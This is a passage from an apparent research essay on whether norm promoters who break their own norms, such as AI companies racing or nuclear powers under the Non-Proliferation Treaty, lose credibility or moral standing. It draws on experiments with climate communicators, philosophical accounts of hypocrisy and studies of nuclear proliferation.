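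The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act and admit that they sometimes do it too. Participants rated them no worse than people who did it and kept quiet. The admission seems to work because it corrects the false impression. In the fifth study, participants did not extend the same forgiveness to hypocrites who confessed to a different but equally serious offence, so candour in general does not explain the result.

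If this theory applies to states and companies, a promoter whose inconsistency goes unnoticed gets credit it does not deserve, and it stands to lose that credit once its audience finds out. A hidden breach should therefore provoke more anger than open racing. Amodei has conceded that leading the field also speeds it up, which gives his audience less reason to feel deceived.

But admitting an inconsistency can backfire. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies, with 3,545 participants in total, that compared speakers who say lying is sometimes acceptable, and behave accordingly, with speakers who condemn all lying and lie anyway. The studies found that people can judge the openly flexible speakers more harshly than the hypocrites.

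The two findings are compatible, because the honest hypocrite upholds the rule and admits to breaking it, while the flexible speaker weakens the rule. A company that says "nobody should be racing, and we are racing too" resembles the honest hypocrite. A government that exempts its army from an AI law is harder to classify. It deceives nobody, since the exemption is public, but it also declares that the rule has exceptions, including one for itself. Jordan and colleagues' theory predicts a mild reaction to such an exemption, and the research on flexible stances predicts a harsher one. Both lines of research studied private individuals, and neither involved treaties or laws.

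### Damage to the messenger and damage to the message

Jordan and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted and liked a character, but did not test whether learning about a hypocrite made people more tolerant of cheating. Research on climate scientists measures people's opinions of both the messenger and the message.

Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what* (2016) describes a first pair of online surveys in which about 3,000 Americans read about a leading climate researcher who advised an audience to fly less and use less energy at home, then learned how the researcher lived. High energy use at home hurt the researcher's credibility more than frequent flying did, perhaps because flying looked like part of the job. Buying carbon offsets restored some of that credibility, but not all of it. If people excuse what a job seems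 to require, they may also excuse an AI company for building AI, at least until it builds more than its stated purpose needs.

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, repeated the exercise with 3,646 participants and added a policy proposal. The researcher recommended one of six policies, including a carbon tax and more nuclear power, and had either an efficient home or a large one with a high energy bill. Participants rated the researcher's credibility on six statements, which Attari and colleagues combined into a scale from −1 to +1. The average rating was 0.51 for the efficient researcher and 0.07 for the wasteful one.

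Support for the policies fell much less than the researcher's credibility. On a five-point scale, it was about 0.2 points lower for five of the policies when the wasteful researcher proposed them. For the sixth, renewable energy, the difference was 0.07 points and could have been due to chance. Credibility fell by 22% of its scale's full range, and policy support by about 5% of its own. Comparing different scales is crude, but the gap is wide. Renewable energy was also the most popular of the six policies, and Attari and colleagues think that strong existing support made the researcher's conduct matter less.

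Attari and colleagues also report that 26 of the 34 participants who found the researcher least credible opposed the carbon tax the researcher had recommended, while 69 of the 81 who found the researcher most credible supported it. But some of the 34 may have distrusted the researcher because they already disliked carbon taxes. The 0.2-point difference is less striking, but it comes from random assignment, so it is a better measure of the effect of inconsistency.

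A separate study with 1,772 participants tested whether a researcher could regain credibility by changing their behavior. Some participants read about a researcher who had partly reformed, either by cutting back from flying all over the world to flying to only two talks a year, or by changing the light bulbs and turning down the thermostat after wasting energy at home. Others read about a complete change of lifestyle or no change. Partial and complete reform both restored credibility to about the level of a researcher with a low carbon footprint. Participants judged the researcher mostly on current behavior.

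That is encouraging for a promoter that starts to comply late. It may be bad news for one that stops complying, because an audience that forgives past noncompliance so quickly may be just as quick to disregard past compliance. Attari and colleagues did not test a researcher who had returned to old habits. Their participants reported only intentions and opinions, a few minutes after reading the story, and were younger and more liberal than Americans in general.

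The penalty also depends on who the promoter is. Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, asked Americans to imagine a leading scientist or a neighbour recommending a renewable electricity plan. They varied whether the speaker's lifestyle was unsustainable, moderately sustainable or exemplary, and analysed 2,204 responses. An unsustainable lifestyle reduced the scientist's credibility from 0.56 to 0.18 and the neighbour's from 0.59 to 0.31. Interest in the plan, on a five-point scale, fell from 3.08 to 2.57 when the scientist was inconsistent, but only from 3.05 to 2.87 when the neighbour was. The leading AI companies present themselves as experts on the dangers of AI, so they should expect the heavier penalty.

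The speaker who never flew and ate no meat or cheese was no more credible than the one who had cut back. The first speaker also drew slightly less interest in the plan, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. Sparkman and Attari relate these findings to earlier research in which people resented "do-gooders" whose behaviour made their own look bad. An AI company may therefore not need a spotless record to be believed, as long as its record does not plainly contradict its advice.

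### What a promoter's conduct reveals about its beliefs

All of these experiments rely on invented people, but *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) studied real ones. Between 2012 and 2015, a campaign called Solarize CT encouraged households in 56 Connecticut towns, with a combined population of 1.4 million, to install solar panels. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador" who promoted the scheme. About a third of the ambassadors installed panels through the scheme themselves, and they recruited 38% more households than those who did not. After adjustment for the type and timing of the campaign, the difference was about 19 installations per town, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 34.

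The ambassadors who installed panels might have been more enthusiastic, or a good local installer might have won over both the ambassador and the neighbours. To rule out these explanations, Kraft-Todd and colleagues used only the differences in installation that came from whether an ambassador's roof was suitable. Shade and roof structure determine whether a house can take panels, but they should be unrelated to the owner's enthusiasm. With this method, they estimated an even larger effect of about 27 extra installations, with an interval from 10 to 45. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study covered only 56 towns, but its direction is fairly secure.

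Their explanation starts from a thought experiment. You learn a little when someone tells you that a wild mushroom is safe, and much more when that person then eats it. Eating it is a "credibility-enhancing display", a kind of costly signal. On this account, an ambassador without panels fails to persuade because neighbours conclude that the ambassador does not really think panels are a good idea.

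Three online experiments tested this. In the first, 200 people read an ambassador's appeal and rated how likely they would be to install solar panels on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 if the ambassador had panels and 3.97 if not. In the second, 399 people also imagined overhearing the ambassador's true opinion of solar power, given in confidence. The average was 4.89 when the ambassador had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when the ambassador had installed panels but privately thought them useless.

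That second experiment is the best evidence on how inconsistency affects an audience. When participants knew what the ambassador believed, the effect of having panels fell by about two-thirds. Inconsistency weakened the message mainly because people inferred that the promoter did not believe it. A third experiment, with 1,206 people, found a similar but smaller effect for four habits that were rare at the time, including wearing a mask when ill and buying only second-hand goods.

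Most households were unfamiliar with solar panels, so they had reason to treat the ambassador's choice as information about the panels. The dangers of future AI models are even harder for outsiders to judge, so a company's conduct could influence its audience at least as much.

But the analogy is imperfect. An ambassador who believed in solar power had good reason to install it whatever the neighbours did, while a company that believes racing is dangerous may still race because its rivals do. Continued building is therefore weaker evidence of disbelief than an ambassador's failure to install panels, at least for an audience that accepts the company's account of the competition. That audience will also want to know what the company's leaders think in private. It has no overheard conversation to rely on, so the nearest substitutes are leaked documents and testimony from former employees.

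Acting on a belief does not always persuade others, either. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) told 2,856 Americans about an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a protest. They had predicted that this would affect support for oil and gas drilling, but it did not reduce that support. Drilling is familiar and politically divisive in America, so participants may not have needed a scientist's behaviour to form an opinion.

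### Support that does not wait for others

An audience that believes a promoter's warning might still refuse to accept a burden that the promoter will not share. If publics thought that way, inconsistency would damage a norm even when nobody doubted the danger.

Evidence from climate policy suggests that many people do not want their country's restraint to depend on whether other countries show the same restraint. For *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2014) surveyed citizens of the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for limiting the use of fossil fuels if and only if other countries did the same. Respondents were much more willing to enforce cooperation by linking climate to other issues, so that a country that failed to cooperate would face consequences on those issues.

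A public with these preferences would not abandon a safety rule merely because the country promoting it had broken it. It would also want to punish others for breaking the rule, but Chow and Levin found that punishment was harder to justify when the accused could point to the accuser's own conduct. Inconsistency may therefore weaken a country's ability to make others limit themselves without reducing its willingness to limit itself.

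In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (2023), Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions. They found that one government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy in another country only when the pledge was unconditional. They concluded that conditional promises ("we will if you will") were better suited to winning support at home. Anthropic's offer to slow down is also conditional, so it may reassure the company's employees and American supporters more than it moves the Chinese public. Chinese negotiators might still value it, since a bargain consists of conditional promises.

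Some research does find that people care what other countries do. For example, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found in 2013 that publics prefer climate agreements with broad participation. This fits Tingley and Tomz's result if people are willing to act alone but more willing to act together. In that case, a promoter's failure to join would reduce support for a norm but not eliminate it.

Public support for limits may also depend more on what other countries do in the case of AI than in the case of climate change. A country that cuts its emissions alone still prevents some warming, whereas much of the value of limiting AI depends on what rivals do. Voters who would accept higher fuel prices might not accept falling behind a military rival. An experiment could test this by asking Americans about a limit on powerful models, varying whether China had accepted the same limit, and asking Chinese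 respondents the same question with the United States as the rival. Until this is tested, the climate results are only weak evidence that publics would support AI limits that a rival rejects.

### From survey respondents to governments

Most participants in these experiments were members of the American public, many recruited through websites that pay small sums for completing surveys. The governments and companies that adopt AI safety norms may reason differently. Chow and Levin expected similar effects in other countries but tested only Americans. They told Duck of Minerva's interview series *6+1 Questions* (2024) that they had also wanted to survey American political elites but lacked the resources.

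Chow and Levin told respondents something many of them had not known and measured what changed, whereas officials usually know a promoter's record already. A foreign ministry that has followed American policy for decades would learn nothing new from the same information. It may react less to each new charge of hypocrisy, but only because its distrust already reflects the record. The experiment therefore measures the effect of learning about an inconsistency, which can be larger or smaller than the effect of the inconsistency itself.

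Governments also differ in how much they depend on the promoter for information. The United States and China can employ specialists to test models and judge the danger, so they have less need to infer it from a company's behavior. Smaller governments without such staff are more like the households in Connecticut.

Public opinion can still influence governments indirectly, by making a policy easier or harder to defend, but the link is weak even in a democracy. Attari and colleagues cite research showing that American legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. A shift of 0.2 points on a five-point scale may not change a law's chances of passing unless campaigners or opponents use it.

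Participants in the surveys also answered within minutes of learning about the inconsistency, whereas governments negotiate over years, during which a promoter can start following the norm or break it again. Indiana University noted that nobody yet knew whether the loss of credibility lasts. The solar campaign is the main exception to these limits because it recorded what people did over a longer period, but a household deciding whether to buy panels had no rival to worry about.

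## Whether inconsistency takes away the right to ask

The experiments show that people hold inconsistency against those who promote a norm. Philosophers and international lawyers ask whether people are right to do so, and what the inconsistency gives them grounds to reject.

### Three claims in one accusation

Suppose an AI company asks its rivals to test, before releasing each new model, whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. A rival calls the company a hypocrite. The rival could mean that the test is not worth running, that this company has no business demanding it, or that nobody should believe the company about the danger. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

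- The norm is wrong. The company has run the test for years and everyone trusts its reports, but the test is badly designed and misses the abilities it is meant to find.
- The company lacks standing. The test works, and the company has published data that let its rivals confirm this, but it skipped the test on its own latest model to save a month. The rivals believe the company and have good reason to run the test. They can still tell it to stop reproaching them.
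- Nobody believes the company. The test works and the company always runs it, but a forged memo has convinced the rivals that it does not.

In politics, people often treat an accusation of hypocrisy as if it settled whether the hypocrite's demand is right. *Hypocrisy in Politics* (O'Brien and Whelan, 2022) gives the example of a student who campaigned for Oxford to remove a statue of the imperialist Cecil Rhodes while holding a Rhodes scholarship. Some critics treated the scholarship as a reason to keep the statue, but it was at most a reason to object to that student as a campaigner.

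### When "you do it too" is relevant

Logicians traditionally class the "you too" reply (*tu quoque*) as a fallacy. If a company that releases untested models criticizes a competitor for doing the same, the competitor's models are no less dangerous because of the critic's conduct. The reply counts against the norm only with a further premise that connects the accuser's conduct to the norm's merits. *Whataboutism in International Law* (Lieblich, 2024) examines when such a connection exists.

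Customary international law consists of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires or allows it. Because contrary practice can change a customary rule, other states' violations can be evidence that the rule has lapsed. But the violators must also believe that the rule no longer binds them. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state that defends its conduct by claiming an exception confirms the rule.

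Inconsistency also matters in reciprocal agreements, because one side's serious breach can release the other. This does not apply to humanitarian rules. In 2000, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a "you too" defence, reasoning that armies owe civilians protection whatever the enemy does. An AI treaty could contain both kinds of duty. A limit on computing power might lapse if a rival broke it, but a ban on using AI to select civilians as targets should not.

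A breach can also reveal that a norm is harder to follow than its promoter admitted. Carey (2024) argues in *Hypocrisy and Epistemic Injustice* that influential people who falsely claim to meet a demanding standard mislead others about how much morality can reasonably require. If a laboratory advertised six months of safety testing and secretly did two weeks, its rivals would have reason to ask whether six months was feasible. They would need to find out why the laboratory cut the testing short, because impossibility would support revising the norm and greed would not.

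### Why a hypocrite might lose standing

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace starts from the fact that blame is unpleasant and everyone has an interest in being spared it. Wrongdoers give up that protection, but Wallace argues that people who blame them owe it to them to accept criticism for the same offence. Hypocrites expose others to criticism while shielding themselves, and so treat their own interests as more important than other people's. For Wallace, this violates the equal standing of persons, on which morality rests.

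Macalester Bell objects that people also blame others in petty, mean and arrogant ways, and nobody concludes that they have lost the right to blame. Wallace may have shown that hypocrisy is a fault, but that does not explain why it takes away the right to blame when other faults do not. Fritz and Miller (2019), in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*, add that Wallace's explanation covers only blame that affects its target, so it leaves out hypocrites who silently resent others, even though Wallace thinks they are also in the wrong.

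Fritz and Miller try to supply the missing step with their own account in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018). In their example, Jeff and Kate both cheat in a law school admission test, and Jeff reproaches Kate. Fritz and Miller argue that Jeff loses his standing because he has a "differential blaming disposition", meaning that he is disposed to blame others for cheating but not himself, without a good reason for the difference. They argue that people have the right to blame one another because they are moral equals. Jeff implicitly rejects that equality by being disposed to blame only others, and anyone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, just as a son who disowns his parents cannot later claim an inheritance as their son. Petty people keep their standing because being petty does not in itself involve rejecting equality.

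On this account, a bad record alone does not remove someone's standing to blame others. Someone who keeps lying out of weakness, and feels awful every time, may still blame other liars. Jeff could regain his standing by judging his own cheating as he judges Kate's.

The account may rule out too much criticism. Fritz and Miller consider a woman who blames herself and everyone else for lying, except for one person she is infatuated with. They accept that she also loses the standing to blame anyone for lying. Governments routinely excuse in their allies what they condemn in their rivals, so by this reasoning hardly any government would have the standing to criticise another. It is also doubtful that people forfeit a right by rejecting equality. A racist denies that people are equal but keeps the right not to be assaulted. Fritz and Miller make an exception for rights that nobody can lose, but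 they would then need to show that the right to blame can be lost.

Both accounts concern blame, but most promotion of AI safety norms consists of requests and proposals. A company that proposes a rule for everyone, including itself, claims no privilege, even if it keeps building while there is no such rule. It would have a problem if it condemned its rivals for doing the same. An exemption for the promoter alone is harder to defend, because the promoter needs a reason that others could not equally give. Standing therefore depends less on whether a promoter already follows its norm than on whether it judges itself as it judges others.

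### Standing between states

In *Waving the Banner of Democracy*, Nili (2024) tests these ideas on the sanctions that democracies impose on autocracies, and poses three puzzles. The "inaction puzzle" is why a country's own failings should weaken its duty to act against wrongdoing abroad. The "ambivalence puzzle" is why an accusation of hypocrisy can seem both evasive and fair. The "preemption puzzle" is why a government that admits its failings still faces the accusation.

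Nili thinks that appeals to equality solve none of them satisfactorily, partly because judging someone need not involve claiming to be better. When Israeli judges made Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu attend the opening of his corruption trial in 2020, they were denying that he stood above other citizens, without having to claim that they were superior to him. If inconsistent critics caused offence by claiming superiority, admitting their own faults should remove the offence. Yet Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said in 2021 that foreign officials still made "the occasional dig" about American democracy, even though the United States was confronting its problems openly.

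Nili proposes instead that hypocrites pretend to have better motives than they do. This explains the preemption puzzle, because a government that confesses to a bad record gives nobody a reason to think better of its motives. Chow and Levin's experiments fit this only in part, since admitting a fault and describing improvements won back some approval in only one of their two stories.

To solve the inaction puzzle, Nili distinguishes actions that anyone can carry out properly, whatever their motives, from actions that need sustained care. A selfish man who finds a neighbour's frightened teenage son alone at night should take him home, even if he does it only to impress someone. The same man should not volunteer to be the boy's guardian for two years, because he would probably neglect him. Cancelling the visas of corrupt officials is like taking the boy home, while broad economic sanctions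 are like the guardianship. A government that does not care about the people living under its sanctions is unlikely to notice who is going hungry, or to adjust the sanctions when it should.

The ambivalence puzzle has a similar solution. An autocracy accused of killing dissidents evades a serious charge if it talks only about its accuser. But sanctions can also do serious harm, so it is fair to ask whether a government that imposes them cares about the values it cites.

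For AI, this suggests that a promoter with suspect motives can reasonably ask for a fixed limit that outsiders can check, because the limit works the same way whatever the promoter's motives. The promoter has a weaker claim to continuing discretion, such as the power to decide each year which foreign companies may buy advanced chips. A weakness of Nili's account is that it turns most of the question of standing into one of trust. On this account, if a government with excellent motives exempted itself from its own rule, others would have little to complain about, yet many people would still think the exemption unfair.

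Lieblich treats fairness as central but limits where it applies. If Jamal sues Nur for breaking a contract, Nur cannot defend herself by showing that he let someone else off for the same thing or broke a contract with a third person. But if Jamal is a public official punishing Nur for an offence, both complaints are relevant, because officials have a duty to apply the law evenly and to obey it themselves. The "you too" reply therefore has moral weight when the accuser is exercising public power.

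States sometimes act like Jamal the private litigant and sometimes like Jamal the official. A government pursues its own claim when it brings a trade dispute, but it acts in the name of others when it votes for sanctions in the UN Security Council or says it is defending the "rules-based order". Differences in power matter too. Lieblich thinks Nicaragua's complaint about American double standards carries more weight than an American complaint about Nicaragua's.

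A relevant complaint of inconsistency obliges the accuser to explain why the cases differ or how it will correct the unfairness, but it almost never makes the accused's own act permissible. In 2023, for example, a South African official objected to the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin because the court had never indicted Tony Blair or George W. Bush over Iraq. On Lieblich's view, the court owed South Africa an answer, but the objection did not excuse the acts named in the warrant.

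By this reasoning, competitors cannot complain that a company owes them fairness when it asks them to match its safety rules, because the company is a private party. Their complaint would be stronger if a government enforced rules that the company had helped to write. Similarly, China is powerful enough that its complaints about American conduct on AI carry less moral weight than the same complaints from a small country would. But China's refusal to cooperate would damage a norm far more than a small country's would, so the government with the strongest moral complaint may not be the one whose complaint matters most in practice.

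### Hypocrisy as a normal part of politics

Most philosophers who write about standing treat hypocrisy as a fault, but theorists of organised hypocrisy regard it as a normal and sometimes useful result of conflicting demands. In Krasner's main example, rulers affirm that every state is sovereign within its borders, yet powerful states intervene in weaker ones when it suits them. As Lipson explains, Krasner thinks states usually put material interests ahead of the norm because no authority stands above them to enforce it. Brunsson sees a benefit in such inconsistency, because an organisation can meet some demands with words and others with actions, which lets people with incompatible aims keep working together. O'Brien and Whelan make a related point about democracies, where politicians must compromise and so sometimes support positions they do not fully hold.

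If this is right, audiences should be used to inconsistency, and a norm can outlast a great deal of it, as sovereignty has for centuries. But organised hypocrisy can preserve a safety norm as a shared statement without making anyone safer. Sovereignty remains useful when states violate it, because an invasion of one country leaves most other borders intact. A norm against releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic might fail completely after a single violation.

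A more hopeful argument is that hypocrisy constrains the hypocrite. Jon Elster, a political theorist, writes of its "civilising force" in public debate. Speakers who want something for selfish reasons have to defend it on impartial grounds. If the proposal suits them too perfectly, nobody will believe those grounds, so they have to concede something. After appealing to a principle, they also find it awkward to abandon it when it becomes inconvenient. A company that secretly wanted a testing law to burden its rivals would have to propose one that also burdened itself, and might then have to obey it.

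Frank Schimmelfennig found such a constraint in the European Union's enlargement. For decades, western European governments had declared that their community was open to all of Europe's democracies. After communism fell, several of them expected to lose money or influence if poorer eastern countries joined. Supporters of enlargement reminded these governments of their declarations, and they could not openly refuse without discrediting themselves, a situation scholars call "rhetorical entrapment". Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

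The trap works only if the promoter cares about its reputation and cannot easily disown what it said. To disown their words, the European governments would have had to renounce the purpose of their own union. A company can delete a pledge from its website, as Google did with its promise not to build AI for weapons. *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* (Millar, 2024) describes the evidence on the wider practice of "naming and shaming" governments for human rights abuses as mixed.

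### The limits of hypocrisy and of exposing it

In a 2009 article on American dominance after the Cold War, Martha Finnemore argues that judicious hypocrisy is useful because, like good manners, it helps people reconcile their ideals with their interests. But she argues that unrestrained hypocrisy discredits the values a dominant power claims to defend and makes others less willing to regard its position as legitimate. Without that legitimacy, the power has to coerce or pay them.

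Henry Farrell and Finnemore applied this to leaks in *The End of Hypocrisy* (Foreign Affairs, 2013). They argued that Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden had harmed the United States less by revealing secrets than by making its hypocrisy hard to deny. Allied governments had known or suspected much of what the leaks contained, and could overlook it as long as nobody forced them to acknowledge it. Once the documents were public, those governments had to answer to their own voters.

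This argument, like the experiments on false signals, implies that a state or company that promotes a norm risks more by secretly breaking it, or by hiding a military programme that contradicts its public position, than by racing openly or publishing an exemption.

Exposing hypocrisy may still fail to improve anyone's conduct. Millar points out that accusing a state of hypocrisy means treating the principle it violated as valuable, and usually the political order around it too. The accusation therefore suits people who want to reform that order better than people who want to replace it. Someone who believes nobody should build more powerful AI gains little by showing that a company broke its own testing policy, because a company that followed the policy perfectly would still be building more powerful AI.

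Millar's other main criticism is that accusing a powerful actor of hypocrisy draws attention to its consistency and away from the merits of the principle. The accused can then answer by lowering its standards. A company that promises independent testing but does not arrange it can become consistent by withdrawing the promise. Critics who want the testing still have to argue that it is necessary, which they could have done without mentioning hypocrisy.

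### The case that states ignore hypocrisy

Polansky (2024), in *Hypocrisy Is Not a Real Problem in World Politics*, doubts that hypocrisy does states much harm. Polansky finds little evidence for many commentators' claim that governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America declined to support Ukraine because they resented American double standards. Plenty of speeches expressed this resentment, but the governments also had material interests at stake. These governments have been inconsistent too. In 1956 many non-aligned countries condemned the British, French and Israeli attack on Egypt but said almost nothing about the Soviet invasion of Hungary in the same weeks.

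Polansky also argues that Finnemore never shows how hypocrisy harms the state that practises it, or traces any such harm to other states' perceptions of the hypocrisy. He draws a parallel with the political scientist Daryl Press's work on threats, which found that governments judge an adversary's credibility mainly by its present capabilities and interests, and much less by whether it kept its word before. Polansky concedes that states are not perfectly rational and must give some weight to past behaviour when they are unsure of each other's intentions.

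He is right that speeches are weak evidence, but a lack of proof that hypocrisy does serious damage does not prove that the damage is small. Resentment can also work alongside interest, since even a small grievance can sway a government that was nearly indifferent. Press's finding about threats, which depend on the power to carry them out, transfers only partly to safety norms. A promise of mutual restraint depends on whether the other side will hold back when it could go ahead, and its past conduct is evidence of that.

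To settle the dispute, researchers would need cases in which a promoter's reputation changed but the audience's interests did not. Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 come close. Researchers could compare how governments voted on American proposals about internet security before and after that date. They would have to separate countries that learned they were targets of American spying, and so had a material grievance, from countries that learned only that the United States did what it condemned. If the second group's votes did not change, that would support Polansky. A change would support Farrell and Finnemore's claim that public exposure matters in itself, especially if officials in those countries had already known about the spying.

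Votes may not show the full effect of distrust, because a distrusted promoter may still win agreement by offering more in return. Researchers should also record what aid, market access or concessions the promoter gave, and whether similar countries asked less of a promoter with a better record. Confidential records such as cabinet minutes would also help, because a minister who complains of double standards at a press conference may be performing, but has less reason to do so in private. If the minutes show that ministers discussed only trade and security, the public complaint was probably an excuse.

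## Nuclear weapons: possessors who ask others to abstain

For more than half a century, five countries with nuclear weapons have asked the rest of the world not to build any. Scholars have studied this case more than any other to find out whether countries are less willing to adopt or comply with a norm when its promoters don't follow it themselves. Countries seem to decide whether to build a bomb mostly for reasons other than the five countries' conduct, which appears to matter more when the five ask everyone else to accept stricter rules.

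### The bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five members to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire any, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear industries under arrangements called safeguards. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise about disarmament, which is in Article VI.

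Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a single sentence, commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and to disarm, and to negotiate a further treaty on general disarmament. It sets no deadline for eliminating nuclear weapons and provides no way to verify that they are gone.

Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, recounts that China's first nuclear test in 1964 alarmed the American government, while the Soviet Union wanted to keep Germany and Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons. The two governments' treaty drafts contained no duty to disarm. Countries without nuclear weapons insisted on one to balance their own pledge not to acquire them.

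American officials thought Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed them to little. In 1969 Spurgeon Keeny, a White House aide, told Henry Kissinger that it was "an essentially hortatory statement" and "presents no problems". Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, quoted that memo at a 2012 congressional hearing, which the House Armed Services Committee published as *Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2013). Rademaker argued that the United States had more than complied, because the article requires negotiation and Washington had negotiated a series of arms agreements with Moscow. Thomas Graham, an arms control envoy under President Clinton, replied that the other countries had expected something in return for giving up nuclear weapons. They had most wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, which was still not in force.

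Most of the treaty's non-nuclear members go further than Graham. Scheinman explains that they believe Article VI obliges the five nuclear-weapon states to achieve disarmament as well as pursue it, and a non-binding 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice supports them. They therefore see the five as in breach of the treaty, while Rademaker reads it as giving the five an exemption, which they are using. Lawyers may never settle this, but most of the states being asked to abstain hold the view less favourable to the five.

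### The linkage hypothesis

The linkage hypothesis holds that disarmament by nuclear-armed countries raises other countries' support for non-proliferation. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, tried to identify every argument for and against it. His 2013 Belfer Center summary, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes direct from indirect links. In a direct link, a nuclear power's conduct leads another country to build a bomb. In an indirect link, it leads a country that does not want a bomb to refuse to help enforce the rules against countries that do. Some critics see no link. Others expect disarmament to encourage proliferation, because an ally that relies on American nuclear weapons for protection might want its own if America disarmed.

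Knopf sorts the possible causes into five families.

- Security: a country preoccupied with a neighbour may not care what the five do, unless the neighbour is one of them. Indian elites often cite China's nuclear weapons as a reason why India needed the bomb.
- Institutions: the treaty is an exchange of promises, so members that expect the nuclear powers to default may hold back part of what they promised themselves.
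- Norms: if the strongest countries keep nuclear weapons, others may come to think that a modern power ought to have them.
- Domestic politics: a government that wants to accept tougher inspections has to defend them at home, and opponents could point out that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain.
- Psychology: people react strongly to unfair treatment, and leaders may withhold cooperation out of resentment even when cooperating would serve their interests.

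In the Belfer Center summary, Knopf considers the most powerful reason to expect a link between disarmament and nonproliferation to be unfairness, which combines norms and psychology. The nuclear powers have asked other countries to take on new duties, such as the Additional Protocol, which helps IAEA inspectors detect secret programmes. But many of those countries think the nuclear powers have not yet met their original obligation to pursue disarmament.

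Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament will tend to increase support for non-proliferation, though the effect is likely to be modest. He reasons that none of the arguments on either side holds everywhere, so some link probably exists in some circumstances. He weighs arguments rather than measuring the effect, so the link could still be too rare or weak to influence policy.

Knopf observes that American officials often cite the thousands of warheads their country has dismantled since the Cold War as a sign of commitment to disarmament, but non-nuclear states give more weight to policies suggesting that the nuclear powers intend to keep some weapons indefinitely. A government that scraps old warheads while ordering missiles meant to last for decades shows that it does not expect to give up its arsenal. He thinks the US Senate could send an especially strong signal by ratifying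 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Participants in the solar panel experiments likewise cared more about the ambassador's beliefs than about whether the ambassador owned panels.

### Decisions to build weapons

The main statistical test of the hypothesis is *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (Kroenig, 2016), which used data from 1945 to 2011. It found no evidence that the size of the American arsenal was related to whether other countries explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave others sensitive help with building them, or how they voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council.

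In a 2012 draft of the article, which the House Armed Services Committee printed with its hearing, Kroenig used yearly data until 2000 on every country without nuclear weapons. He estimated whether the number of American warheads changed the chance that a country would start exploring, pursuing or acquiring its own. That number ranged from six in 1945 to 31,255 in 1967. He allowed for wealth, industrial capacity, military rivalry, protection by a nuclear power and several other influences. Countries with a rival and countries with enough industry were more likely to take each of the three steps, but the size of the American arsenal made no detectable difference.

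Countries outside America's alliances acquired nuclear weapons seven times, too few for Kroenig to do more than compare averages. The American arsenal averaged 18,912 warheads when such countries acquired nuclear weapons and 18,444 when they did not.

A few of the dozens of tests found a relationship, always in the opposite direction to the linkage hypothesis. For example, American allies were more likely to explore nuclear weapons while the United States was cutting its arsenal. With so many tests, a few results like this could easily arise by chance, and Kroenig does not rely on them.

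The null result is weaker evidence than the thousands of observations suggest. The draft counts only nine acquisitions of nuclear weapons, two of them by allies. Kroenig was also testing the effect of the American arsenal's size, which is the same for every country in a given year, so the data from 1945 to 2000 contain only 56 values of it. With so little variation, the test could easily miss a modest effect, which is all Knopf expects.

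The Security Council votes are a poor measure of what non-nuclear states think. Kroenig analysed 375 votes on 25 resolutions, but the nuclear powers cast about a third of those votes because they hold five of the council's 15 seats. Counting votes also leaves out any proposal that diplomats weakened or abandoned beforehand because they expected resistance.

A more basic problem is that warhead counts show roughly how much destruction a country could cause and whether its arsenal is growing, but not what the country intends. It can halve its arsenal and still plan to keep the rest forever. Kroenig finds it hard to believe that Iran would have abandoned its nuclear ambitions if the United States had agreed to deploy 1,000 strategic warheads instead of 1,550. He is surely right, but with 1,000 warheads the United States would still have been asking Iran to forgo weapons it kept for itself. None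 of the five has ever given up its weapons, so there is no data on what would happen if one did.

Kroenig acknowledges that his measures may be too crude, and that the effects of disarmament might appear in norms and diplomacy instead. He doubts that this would matter much, since people most want to know whether nuclear weapons spread. On that question, historical cases mostly support him. Scheinman, a former American non-proliferation envoy, notes that Iran and North Korea accelerated their secret programmes in the 1990s and 2000s while the United States and Russia were making deep cuts. In the same period South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Scheinman calls the record largely inconclusive and thinks security concerns best explain the known cases of proliferation.

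Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons were protected by another country's arsenal. Kori Schake, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, told the House Armed Services Committee that some thirty countries had the science and industry for a weapons programme, and that most were close American allies that had chosen not to start one. She considered reliable American security guarantees the main reason. Gartzke and Kroenig cite statistical work by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber that supports her view, finding that nuclear guarantees reduce the incentive to develop a bomb. The exceptions Schake gave also had little to do with American disarmament. Sweden thought nuclear weapons would make it a Soviet target, and South Africa's outgoing government did not want its successors to have them.

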